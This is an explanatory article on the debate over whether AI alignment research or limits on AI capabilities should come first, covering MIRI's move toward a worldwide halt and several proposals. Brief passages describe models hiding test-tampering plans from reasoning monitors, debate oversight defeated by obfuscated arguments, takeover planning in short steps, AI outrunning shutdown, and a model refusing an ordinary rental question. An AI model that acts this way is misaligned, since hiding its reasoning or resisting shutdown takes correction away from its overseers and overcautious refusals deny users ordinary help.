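# Alignment research or limits on AI capabilities: how AI safety strategists disagree about which comes first

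## The two kinds of work and the possible orders between them

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the field concerns the danger that companies will build systems more capable than people at most tasks, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that people will permanently lose control of them. Two responses dominate the discussion. *Alignment research* is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. *Capability limits* are rules, agreements or company decisions that slow, cap or stop the development of more capable AI. People who agree about the danger still disagree about which response should come first, and their answers shape which projects donors fund and what campaigners ask of governments.

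### What each kind of work involves

Alignment research and limits on AI capabilities both concern *frontier AI*, the most capable systems at a given time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses "safety research" to cover alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing. Many writers use "alignment" and "safety research" interchangeably.

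One example of alignment research is studying how training affects the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Developers can have a second program read this reasoning and flag signs of an unintended goal, such as a plan to pass a test by tampering with it. If developers also penalise the model in training whenever such a plan appears, the model may drop the plan, or it may learn to carry it out without writing it down. In the second case, developers lose their best way to detect the problem. Researchers try to find out which kinds of training lead to each result. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), lists refraining from penalising the written reasoning among the safer but more expensive ways to build AI.

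The same group, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and policy proposals, has proposed a concrete limit on capabilities. It is based on *compute*, meaning the specialised chips that AI companies depend on and the data centres and electricity that run them. The US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, with the code and results made public. That would leave at most 5 per cent for building more capable models, compared with half in Gan's numerical scenario of an unregulated company. Under the proposal, the company could keep selling its existing products, while outside auditors with the access of a trusted employee checked how it used its compute.

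This rule is a form of *pacing*, which slows development without stopping it. A *pause* stops some or all development of more capable systems for a time, and a *halt* stops it with no fixed end, usually by international agreement. (The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" more broadly, to include pauses.) A company or government can also make a *conditional commitment*, a promise to stop or slow development if a stated danger appears or a stated safeguard is missing.

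Capability limits are only one part of AI governance, and much of the rest does not restrict how fast companies develop AI. Reporting duties require a company to disclose what it has built and how it tested it, liability law makes it pay for damage, and audits bring in outsiders to check its conduct. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the research institute GovAI says its researchers developed frameworks for independent reviews of whether frontier companies keep their own safety commitments. A company that passes such a review can still start training a stronger model immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a policy framework that OpenAI wrote, names evaluations for severe risks and comparable transparency reports among the framework's most important requirements. Neither requirement in itself obliges a developer to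 delay its work.

The line between the two kinds of work is not sharp. Auditors would enforce the compute shares that the AI Futures Project proposes, and a duty to test becomes a limit on capabilities once the law forbids a company to proceed after a failed test. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, defines slowing AI broadly. She includes any demand for safety before a specific development, because it implies slower progress even if nobody intends that.

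### Why the two compete

Strategists have to rank the two kinds of work only because resources are limited. Money a donor spends on one can't go to the other. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow", which is one reason he hopes AI systems will do much of the research. Inside companies, as Gan points out, safety research competes for chips with customers and with capability research. Political attention is also limited, and Carlsmith considers widespread political will the first bottleneck for any serious limit on AI capabilities.

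Time may be the scarcest resource. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, notes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He likens political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, because they move so slowly by comparison.

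Limits can help alignment research by giving it more time, which is Carlsmith's basic case for them. The economics paper *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes the wish to "buy time" for protective measures as widespread among frontier AI companies. Alignment research can also help limits, since a rule that stops development when a danger sign appears needs a test that detects the sign.

But a crude limit can hold back the research it was meant to help. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project considers would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for safety experiments. The group would like to exempt safety research but expects it to be hard to tell apart from capability research. Carlsmith sees the same problem in any regime that forbids everything dangerous, because alignment researchers need to work on actual AI systems.

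The two kinds of work are hard to tell apart because of *spillover*, the extent to which safety research also makes AI systems more capable. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. Its own proposal reserves 25 per cent of compute for safety research and leaves only 5 per cent for capability research. In modelling the proposal, the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent on them directly, which would double the effective amount. Its remedy is to have the safety research published, so that a company that disguised capability research as safety research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors.

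### Two unknown quantities

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI of a stated capability will arrive. *Safety productivity* is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Whether alignment research can finish in time without limits on AI capabilities depends largely on both.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) gave rough estimates of the risk from superintelligence and of how quickly alignment research reduces it. By superintelligence he meant AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, removing the risk would take about fifty years, and a superintelligence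 that arrived in 2040 would still carry a 32 per cent risk. If each year of research lowered the risk by five points instead, it would reach zero in 2032, eight years before that date. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and the uncertainty remains. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the monthly chance of catastrophe.

Short timelines leave fewer years for alignment research, but McAleese observes that work on today's methods is more likely to apply to a dangerous system if that system arrives soon and resembles today's. Timelines can also change. McAleese complains that most earlier research treated the arrival date as inevitable and did not ask which date would be best. A proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 addresses that question; according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.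 A forecast of an early date can therefore be a reason for limits, which would make the forecast wrong if they succeeded.

### Five positions

The main answers to the question of order are these.

1. Alignment first. Advanced AI will come whatever anyone does, so effort should go into making it safe. Grace recalls that people around her long pursued ambitious technical plans of this kind while they dismissed slowing AI as hopeless.
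2. Limits first, because alignment needs more time. The Technical Governance Team of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this view, although MIRI itself once put alignment research first. The team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and then to use it for a halt that could last decades.
3. Both in parallel. Researchers need time, and time is worth little unless somebody uses it for research. Carlsmith supports significant effort on limits and rejects the advice that the AI safety community should all but give up technical work.
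4. Limits only when a stated warning sign appears. Slowing AI may cost economic growth and new cures, so society should pay that price only when evidence calls for it. IFP, the Institute for Progress, proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. Once a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to shift compute and staff to other uses, such as new applications.
5. Fast development followed by a pause near the dangerous level. Safety research may be most useful on systems close to the dangerous ones, so any delay should come late. Grace reports this as one of the arguments she has heard against slowing AI now.

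Few people hold one of these views in pure form. Like supporters of a late pause, the AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down when AI systems are already speeding up AI research and are clever enough to help with alignment. But it does not conclude that companies should race until then. Its domestic proposals include measures that it believes the US government could impose today, and its compute rule combines a limit with a safety research budget. Semafor reports that the group also wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause.

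Some positions are also closer than they seem once we separate the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. Carlsmith wants society to "build the brakes" before it knows whether it must use them. MIRI expects society to need them, but argues that even people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should want an Off Switch for other security reasons. Someone who favors limits when a warning sign appears could agree with both about what to build this year and disagree about when to use it.

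### Personal, organisational and societal priorities

Confusion also arises because "what should come first?" can be a question about a career, an organisation's budget or a whole society, and one person can consistently answer differently for each. Carlsmith, for example, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks a wiser civilisation would considerably restrain the development of frontier AI, yet he works at a company that builds it.

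Others share his position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Beatrice Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Signing shows that they want society to be able to slow AI development, but it is weak evidence of how any of them ranks alignment research against limits, and no evidence of whether a particular engineer would do more good by resigning.

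Skills explain part of the gap. Someone who is good at machine learning but bad at lobbying may think limits matter more and still choose alignment research. Similarly, a funder who thinks both kinds of work are equally important may give everything to the one that other funders neglect. So a job, a grant and a signature on an open letter are evidence about different priorities.

### Differential technological development

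Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), an early statement of the problem, treats the two kinds of work as a single question of relative speed. Bostrom argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, and that with some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed *differential technological development*, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Vaccines and sensors, for example, should come before biological weapons. According to the reference entry *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

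He returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics of research limits often say that if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it anyway. The summary *Differential technological development* quotes Bostrom's reply that it still matters when the technology arrives, who develops it and in what context.

A hypothetical example shows how the principle connects the two kinds of work in AI. Suppose alignment needs ten more years at its present pace and dangerous AI is five years away. Doubling the pace of alignment research would close the gap, as would halving the pace of capability research, which would delay dangerous AI to year ten. But if spillover from the faster alignment research brought dangerous AI forward by one year, it would arrive in year four, a year before alignment was ready. The example also leaves out a drawback of delay that McAleese stresses, which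 is that other threats to humanity continue while the world waits for an AI that might reduce them.

The principle assumes that people can speed up one technology without speeding up the other. John von Neumann doubted this in a 1955 article that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes at length. He thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that nobody could suppress the harmful ones without ending technological progress altogether. The spillover objection is a milder version of his, since it allows that some research helps safety more than it helps capabilities.

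People who accept the principle must still decide whether to promote or slow a given technology. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers and because humanity would have to face its risks at some point anyway. By 2014 the same principle bore on the opposite policy, slowing the development of machine superintelligence. An argument map of his book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, places the principle beside that proposal as a general one for weighing the pros and cons.

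## How organisations changed their priorities, 2000 to 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, two years before Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. The institute's original aim was to hasten the arrival of superintelligence. Yudkowsky assumed that a mind more intelligent than any human would also be more moral, so he thought people should build one quickly. He soon decided that he was wrong, a change that MIRI's website timeline dates to between 2000 and 2003. The institute then turned most of its research to the problem that the field would call alignment more than a decade later.

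MIRI has since changed its priorities again and now puts a worldwide halt before alignment research. It publicly explained most of these changes, so its history is unusually easy to follow.

### MIRI's research years

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, an outside history, describes MIRI's original mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do, and credits the institute with some awareness of the risks. This history and MIRI's own account agree that the founders wanted advanced AI to arrive, but differ on how much safety mattered to them in 2000. MIRI's account is more believable on that point because organisations rarely admit to founding mistakes they didn't make.

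In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. This description, less complete than some of MIRI's other accounts, omits the institute's original aim and the years from 2006 to 2012, when it mainly built communities. In that period, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to LessWrong, a forum where much of the field still debates. The institute also helped run an annual conference called the Singularity Summit.

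MIRI began to concentrate on research in 2013, when it took its present name. Its researchers worked on foundational mathematical problems relevant to alignment and ran workshops for outsiders. Soares (2015), then executive director, introduced MIRI to donors as a nonprofit working on "technical obstacles" to beneficial AI. That summer's appeal raised $631,957 from 263 people, more than any previous MIRI appeal. In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and added a second research programme that involved much more engineering.

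MIRI (2017) described its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human AI "has a positive impact on the world". The forum user Roko later found almost the same wording in the latest tax filing he could locate, although MIRI's strategy had changed considerably by then. People who would put alignment research first and people who would put a halt first could both agree with that mission, so mission statements are poor evidence of how an organisation ranks the two.

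By the end of 2020, the people running MIRI's alignment research were disappointed with it. Soares reported that the programme begun in 2017 had largely failed, and MIRI's leaders doubted that other alignment researchers would succeed in time either. MIRI began to scale back this work. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, and Roko counted 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022.

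MIRI spent the two years after 2020 looking for better plans, publishing its views on the strategic situation and debating with other alignment researchers. It did not turn to capability limits in 2020; its leaders still had more hope of a technical solution than of an international agreement, though little hope of either.

### Companies with safety-minded founders

Few people in the field were calling for limits at the time, partly because of how the leading AI companies began. In 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the best of these companies owed their existence to people who worried about AI safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind (now part of Google), had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit, and one headline described it as a company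 to make sure that AI "doesn't destroy the world". Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic as a more careful alternative. By Alexander's account, most of the $580 million that Anthropic raised came from rationalists (the community around LessWrong) and effective altruists (who try to work out where money and careers do the most good).

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI feared the technology they set out to build. Alexander speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under cautious leaders, so that nobody had to race. That can't explain OpenAI, whose founders probably started a race by creating a rival to DeepMind, and Alexander admits that he never fully worked out their thinking. He relied on interviews, press coverage and the companies' announcements, which are good evidence of what founders told recruits and investors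 but weaker evidence of why they acted.

Whatever the motives, people who might have campaigned against the companies ended up working for them, funding them or being friends with those who did. Alexander asked readers to imagine Greenpeace and Exxon belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and all going to the same parties. Two of the largest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which funded them well and gave them access to the newest models. A hostile campaign might have ended that funding and access. It might also have antagonised ordinary AI researchers, from whom the safety teams had to recruit.

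Alexander also expected such a campaign to hurt the wrong companies. He thought that shame works best on people who already care, and that those people ran and staffed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies slowed down, he expected less careful competitors to catch up. He asked whether his readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048.

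Alexander made up those dates, and he noted that the choice looks different if the real ones are 2030 and 2060, because thirty more years might transform alignment research. The worry about competitors is also much weaker if a rule binds every company. He told AI policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded very hard to get. They asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

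### How slowing down became discussable

When Alexander wrote about AI safety, readers most often asked why the movement did not oppose AI companies, so he wrote a post about the question. He could point to two earlier essays that proposed containing AI or slowing its progress. Grace's essay followed in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released, but the argument within the field had started before that release.

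After ChatGPT's release, people outside the field joined the discussion. In early 2023 Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* magazine that demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which produce new models. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. In the same months researchers and executives circulated the 2023 pause letter, and the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Later that year Malo Bourgon, who had just become MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

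Page views and questions from senators are evidence of attention rather than support, and MIRI chose which successes to report. Still, the reaction surprised people who had spent two decades explaining the danger mainly to technical audiences.

### The 2024 update

In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy update ranking policy and public communication above research. It summarised its reasons that April (MIRI, 2024). It had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time, long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward.

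MIRI's leaders had already doubted since 2020 that alignment research would finish in time, and the new models of 2023 deepened their pessimism by impressing some of them more than they had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of MIRI's researchers thought that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what people can do, was less than ten years away. But the way the public and politicians had responded gave MIRI's leaders new hope. MIRI had kept looking for technical plans during its first three years of pessimism, so the events of 2023 probably did more to change its priorities than the state of alignment research did.

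Bourgon wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan he knew of. One colleague recorded a dissent in the update. The colleague agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's lasting advantage was research. They wanted more technical work on questions regulators would need answered, such as how to write safety standards.

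MIRI's finances are some evidence that it believed its stated reasons for turning to policy work. A sceptic could say that it needed a new purpose because its research had failed, and that it would have given the same reasons either way. But at the end of 2024 it had reserves for just over two years, so it was in no hurry to find a fashionable cause, and it told supporters that it did not know how many of the donors who had funded alignment research would fund policy work.

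MIRI also spent its money as it had said it would. By December 2025 it had about seven full-time communications staff and a separate governance team, with only a small amount of alignment research left in-house. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, but the governance team now did most of the "research", so comparing only the headings of the old and new budgets would understate the change. Total spending barely grew, at about $7.1 million in 2025, so MIRI had redirected its spending more than increased it.

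MIRI's 2025 appeal aimed for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from small donors and $1.6 million was matching money. MIRI had not run an appeal for six years, so there is no recent result from its old strategy for comparison. MIRI (2025) said it was addressing only donors willing to let it try unusual projects without justifying each in detail. In June 2026 it reported further generous gifts.

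### Four scenarios and a proposed halt

In a 2025 research agenda, MIRI's Technical Governance Team explained its reasoning for a halt to AI development. It compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rated the risks of each. One of these risks was "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or rulers become permanent.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
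|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little government intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
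| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to disrupt them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The Light-Touch scenario is close to the present situation, but the team doubts that it can last, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. The team also rejects the hope that investing in defensive technology would make the scenario safe, since some weapons, such as biological ones, seem easier to build than to defend against. Amodei and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier described versions of the National Project scenario, which the team considers too dangerous because it combines a race between states with the unsolved problem of alignment.

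In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, AI development slows without a treaty. This requires governments to be able to see what their rivals are building and disrupt it. Both are probably possible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The team called thinking about this scenario "nascent" and asked for more research.

These ratings are the team's own judgements, and the low ones in the first row seem to apply to a world where governments have already agreed to a halt. The team lists the difficulty of reaching that agreement separately as a drawback, along with slower benefits from AI, and admits that a halt is "not a complete strategy". Alignment is still the condition for ending the halt, though MIRI now does little research on it.

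In November 2025 members of the team drafted the kind of treaty they had in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would stop dangerous advances in capabilities while preserving access to today's safe applications. MIRI describes the draft as centred on limits to the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain research. MIRI stated its conclusion more firmly in a June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, than it had in the agenda. It presented a halt as the only one of the four scenarios without an unacceptably large risk of catastrophic harm, and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support one.

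MIRI's leaders differ in tone. On its website, the institute calls stopping AI development altogether until somebody has solved alignment "the only reasonable response". Bourgon was more cautious in a July 2026 interview with the Portuguese news agency Lusa, published by ECO as *Abrandar IA é possível com intervenção dos governos* (2026). He said that a pause might make sense soon, but that whether the world needs one now is a difficult question. He wanted governments to start considering serious proposals early because he did not expect an obvious moment when everyone would know that development had gone too far. He thought governments had to act because no company gains by pausing alone.

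Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a more detailed account of what governments should do. He was one of the first people to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014, and spent the following decade on the technical problem. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes*, a September 2026 interview with Exame, he compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install extractor fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they will not make the potion of immortality work. He wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring, and thinks an agreement between the two would be enough.

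In a memo from the autumn of 2026, MIRI gave another reason for urgency. It expects AI systems soon to be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so a company might not be able to switch off one that went wrong. If so, governments would need the means to stop development before that happens.

### The AI companies after 2023

People at the AI companies also became more willing to discuss limits, but they did not put limits first. In June 2026 Anthropic supported having a way to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI so that society and alignment research could keep up. The employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for help developing the tools to do this. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of leading companies. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #197* that in December Amodei published a second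 essay on pacing, with five elements he wanted in AI legislation.

The number of signatures on the employees' statement reflects careful wording as well as a change of opinion. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi praised the statement for separating preparation for a slowdown from a demand for one now. It also used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause or a shutdown, and it did not spell out the full danger. Zvi thought it said about as much as such a letter could while still attracting those signatories.

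Supporters of a ban did not regard the new language as a victory. In September 2026, Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing the development of superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. His organisation, ControlAI, has circulated a draft bill in the US Congress that would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI development alone.

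Companies also write for different audiences. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, Zvi, in *AI #192*, looked for differences between what it told investors and what it told everyone else, and wrote that the company's actions often seem in tension with one another. An essay on pacing is evidence that a company's leaders want the option of slower development, but weaker evidence of what they would give up for it. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 468* that a slowdown would depend on companies sharing information about the state of their AI development, and on tools for checking both that information and their conduct. Accepting such checks would be better evidence of a company's priorities than another essay.

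### Groups that followed another path

MIRI tried alignment research, despaired of it and turned to limits on AI capabilities, but several other groups did not follow this path. GovAI, for instance, was already working on AI policy when Alexander wrote in 2022, so its policy work did not follow a loss of faith in alignment research. Alexander found the AI policy field short of plans at the time, and joked that whenever he asked for one, people assumed somebody else was working on it.

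Although the companies around him have changed a great deal, Hassabis has kept much the same preference for fast development followed by a late pause. Well before ChatGPT, he suggested that as superintelligence came close, it might be best to pause improvements and have the world's leading mathematicians study the systems. In 2026, according to Bourgon, he was still saying that a pause could be good for safety and coordination.

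MIRI's leaders lost hope in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, and stopped supporting that programme, but the institute continued to sponsor some other alignment research. Carlsmith moved in the opposite direction, leaving a grant-maker for Anthropic, although he favours restraint.

Small groups are easy to miss, because the fullest histories come from organisations with communications staff and enough money to last. A group that tried to campaign for limits in 2015 and closed a year later would probably have left no timeline on a website, and neither would an alignment group that ran out of money before anyone could tell whether its research worked. The published record therefore can't establish how many organisations changed their minds, and it is even weaker evidence of whether those that did were right.

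Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the technical AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to estimate how much political will would reduce the risk that AI systems take over. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports his estimate as about 45 per cent if perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures, which is roughly today's situation. With a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown, the risk falls to about 7 per cent. Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the difference. Part of the reduction comes from giving companies time to apply technical safety work, so somebody has to have done that work. A researcher can therefore believe that political will matters most and still have a good reason to continue technical research.

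## The arguments for each order and the replies

Greenblatt's estimate leaves open how likely a strong international agreement is and how well researchers would use the extra time. People who argue about the order of the two kinds of work divide on five questions:

1. Can researchers solve alignment in the time available?
2. Can anyone enact limits on AI capabilities and enforce them across companies and countries?
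3. Is safety research most useful early, or close to dangerous systems?
4. What harm does each kind of work do?
5. Who is suited to which work?

In her 2022 essay, Grace complained that people around her held alignment and limits on AI to different standards. They worked harder when they met an obstacle to alignment but gave up when they met an obstacle to slowing AI down. If Yudkowsky had treated alignment in 2005 as they treated slowing AI, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up. She tentatively guessed that some attempts to slow AI would be worth making, though she did not claim to know that they would work. She also saw no good reason to think that persuading people to slow down was much harder than the technical plan, which was to design a safe version of a machine able to take over the world before anyone else built a dangerous one.

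The double standard is partly excusable, because a researcher can start on alignment tomorrow with a computer and a colleague, whereas a limit needs the consent of people who profit from not having one. This explains why the field began with research, but not why it gave limits so little thought. Grace based her charge on her own conversations, which she described as one person's view of a large community. The charge also fits 2022 better than 2026, when MIRI and others work on limits full time.

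### Whether researchers can solve alignment in time

Geoffrey Irving leads alignment research and thinks AI development should already have slowed down. He worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that studies how to align superintelligence. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he described the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as versions of one approach. The companies train a model to have a good character, use models to help supervise the training of stronger ones (*scalable oversight*), and monitor the results closely. Irving thinks this could work, but that no one has a strong argument that it will. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive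 within two or three years.

Optimists expect good behaviour to carry over from one model to the next. Irving has disagreed with Amodei about this since 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. As Irving tells it, Amodei thought a company could train a model on plenty of good behaviour, scale it up, and expect that behaviour to generalise. Irving worries that all the evidence comes from models whose work people can still check, and that something important changes once models exceed human ability. He gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when they then trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

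A defender of the companies can answer that Sparrow was a weak model and that a more capable one would apply the same rule to poems. Irving agrees that better models may generalise better. But he had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable an ordinary question about his rental contract, and it had refused as if he were attempting a cyberattack. Two anecdotes are little evidence about superintelligence, but they are a reason not to rely on generalisation without a way to check it.

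Irving also sees a known, unsolved problem with checking. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. The hope was that the honest debater would win by exposing the other's mistakes. Barnes found and fixed several ways to cheat, but one remained. A dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that neither side could locate the flaw in it. Researchers call these *obfuscated arguments*. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw, and the dishonest one could demand to know where. If a very capable model is better at supporting a false claim than at finding what is wrong with it, training the model against a copy of itself could reward convincing falsehoods. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem could affect any form of scalable oversight, though he is not certain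 it will.

Other alignment researchers worry less. The interviewer asked Irving about an argument by Rohin Shah, a former colleague at DeepMind. Shah expects companies to train models mostly on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. He argues that taking over the world would bring no reward within a month, so models would not learn to attempt it. Irving replied that this confuses the length of a plan with the length of its steps. A model could spend a week writing a plan that takes years and then carry it out in steps of less than a week each. Short training tasks therefore don't guarantee that a model won't attempt a takeover, but this doesn't establish that models trained on them will want power, and Irving himself finds it unclear whether a model would choose to do something so harmful.

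Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a more general case against pessimism in a 2023 forum exchange about a pause. A reader had asked him to accept that aligning AI is a harder technical problem than making it more capable. Ngo answered that nobody knows this. He argued that eminent scientists had confidently misjudged which problems were hard before flight and nuclear energy arrived, and that people often underestimate how fast knowledge grows. Another reader pointed out that nothing bad happens if alignment is ready too early, but the result may be a catastrophe if dangerous capabilities come first, so people who don't know which problem is easier should still be wary of speeding up capabilities. Ngo did not dispute this and objected only to the claim that anyone knows which problem is easier.

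Uncertainty about how hard alignment is gives a better argument for more time than for confidence that it is easy or hard. Carlsmith adds that developers need enough time at every stage of AI development, even if AI systems do most of the research. The plans for a short deadline are also incomplete. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd discusses the responses to a public call for such plans. He found fairly complete plans for controlling AI systems and for interpretability, but thinks these only support alignment and don't achieve it.

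### Whether anyone can enact and enforce limits

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whom Grace quotes, expected attempts to slow research through regulation to fail because research creates jobs and cures diseases, and voters, politicians and businesses all want more of it. Yudkowsky objected in 2022 that limits would be hard to enforce, since chips were everywhere and researchers kept improving algorithms and publishing them. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If the leading developers held back, they would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide. This argument counts against partial limits but is compatible with the worldwide moratorium that Yudkowsky demanded a few months later.

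Grace answered that societies often hold back valuable technologies. The US drug regulator barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Safety or ethical concerns have also slowed nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food. Human cloning and human genetic modification are perhaps her best examples, since many countries barely pursue them despite having no explicit agreement. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. She also doubts that economic forces are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

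These cases refute the claim that any profitable technology is unstoppable, but they are weaker evidence about AI in 2026. It is easier to restrain a technology that few businesses use yet, as with modified crops, than one the economy already depends on, as with fossil fuels, and AI has been moving towards that kind of dependence. But a limit on new models could leave existing ones in use. Irving told 80,000 Hours that if all training of new models stopped, people would keep finding better uses for the current ones, perhaps for ten years or more, and that this would bring enormous growth. He added that stronger models would do more, so a stop would give up real benefits.

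Limits may not need a treaty either. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, though no international agreement forbids it. If dangerous AI would kill its own makers, spreading accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. Her comparison is weak because, unlike eating sand, building a slightly better AI model is usually tempting. A model 1 per cent more capable than the last will almost always bring profit and do no serious harm, until a step that nobody can identify in advance does cause serious harm. If 99 companies judge the next step too dangerous and one disagrees, that company can take it alone.

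A common objection to slowing down is that a less careful rival will win the race. Grace tested it with a simple game between two players, each with ten units of wealth. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then added a chance that if either player builds, both lose all their wealth. The table shows the average result for one player, "you", in three versions of the game.

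| Chance that building destroys everything | Both build | Only you build | Only your rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

With these payoffs, a player should build whatever the rival does if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent, and should never build if it is above 90 per cent. The usual picture of an arms race is the case with no danger. At 50 per cent, the best choice is to copy the rival, so two players who trust each other can both safely abstain.

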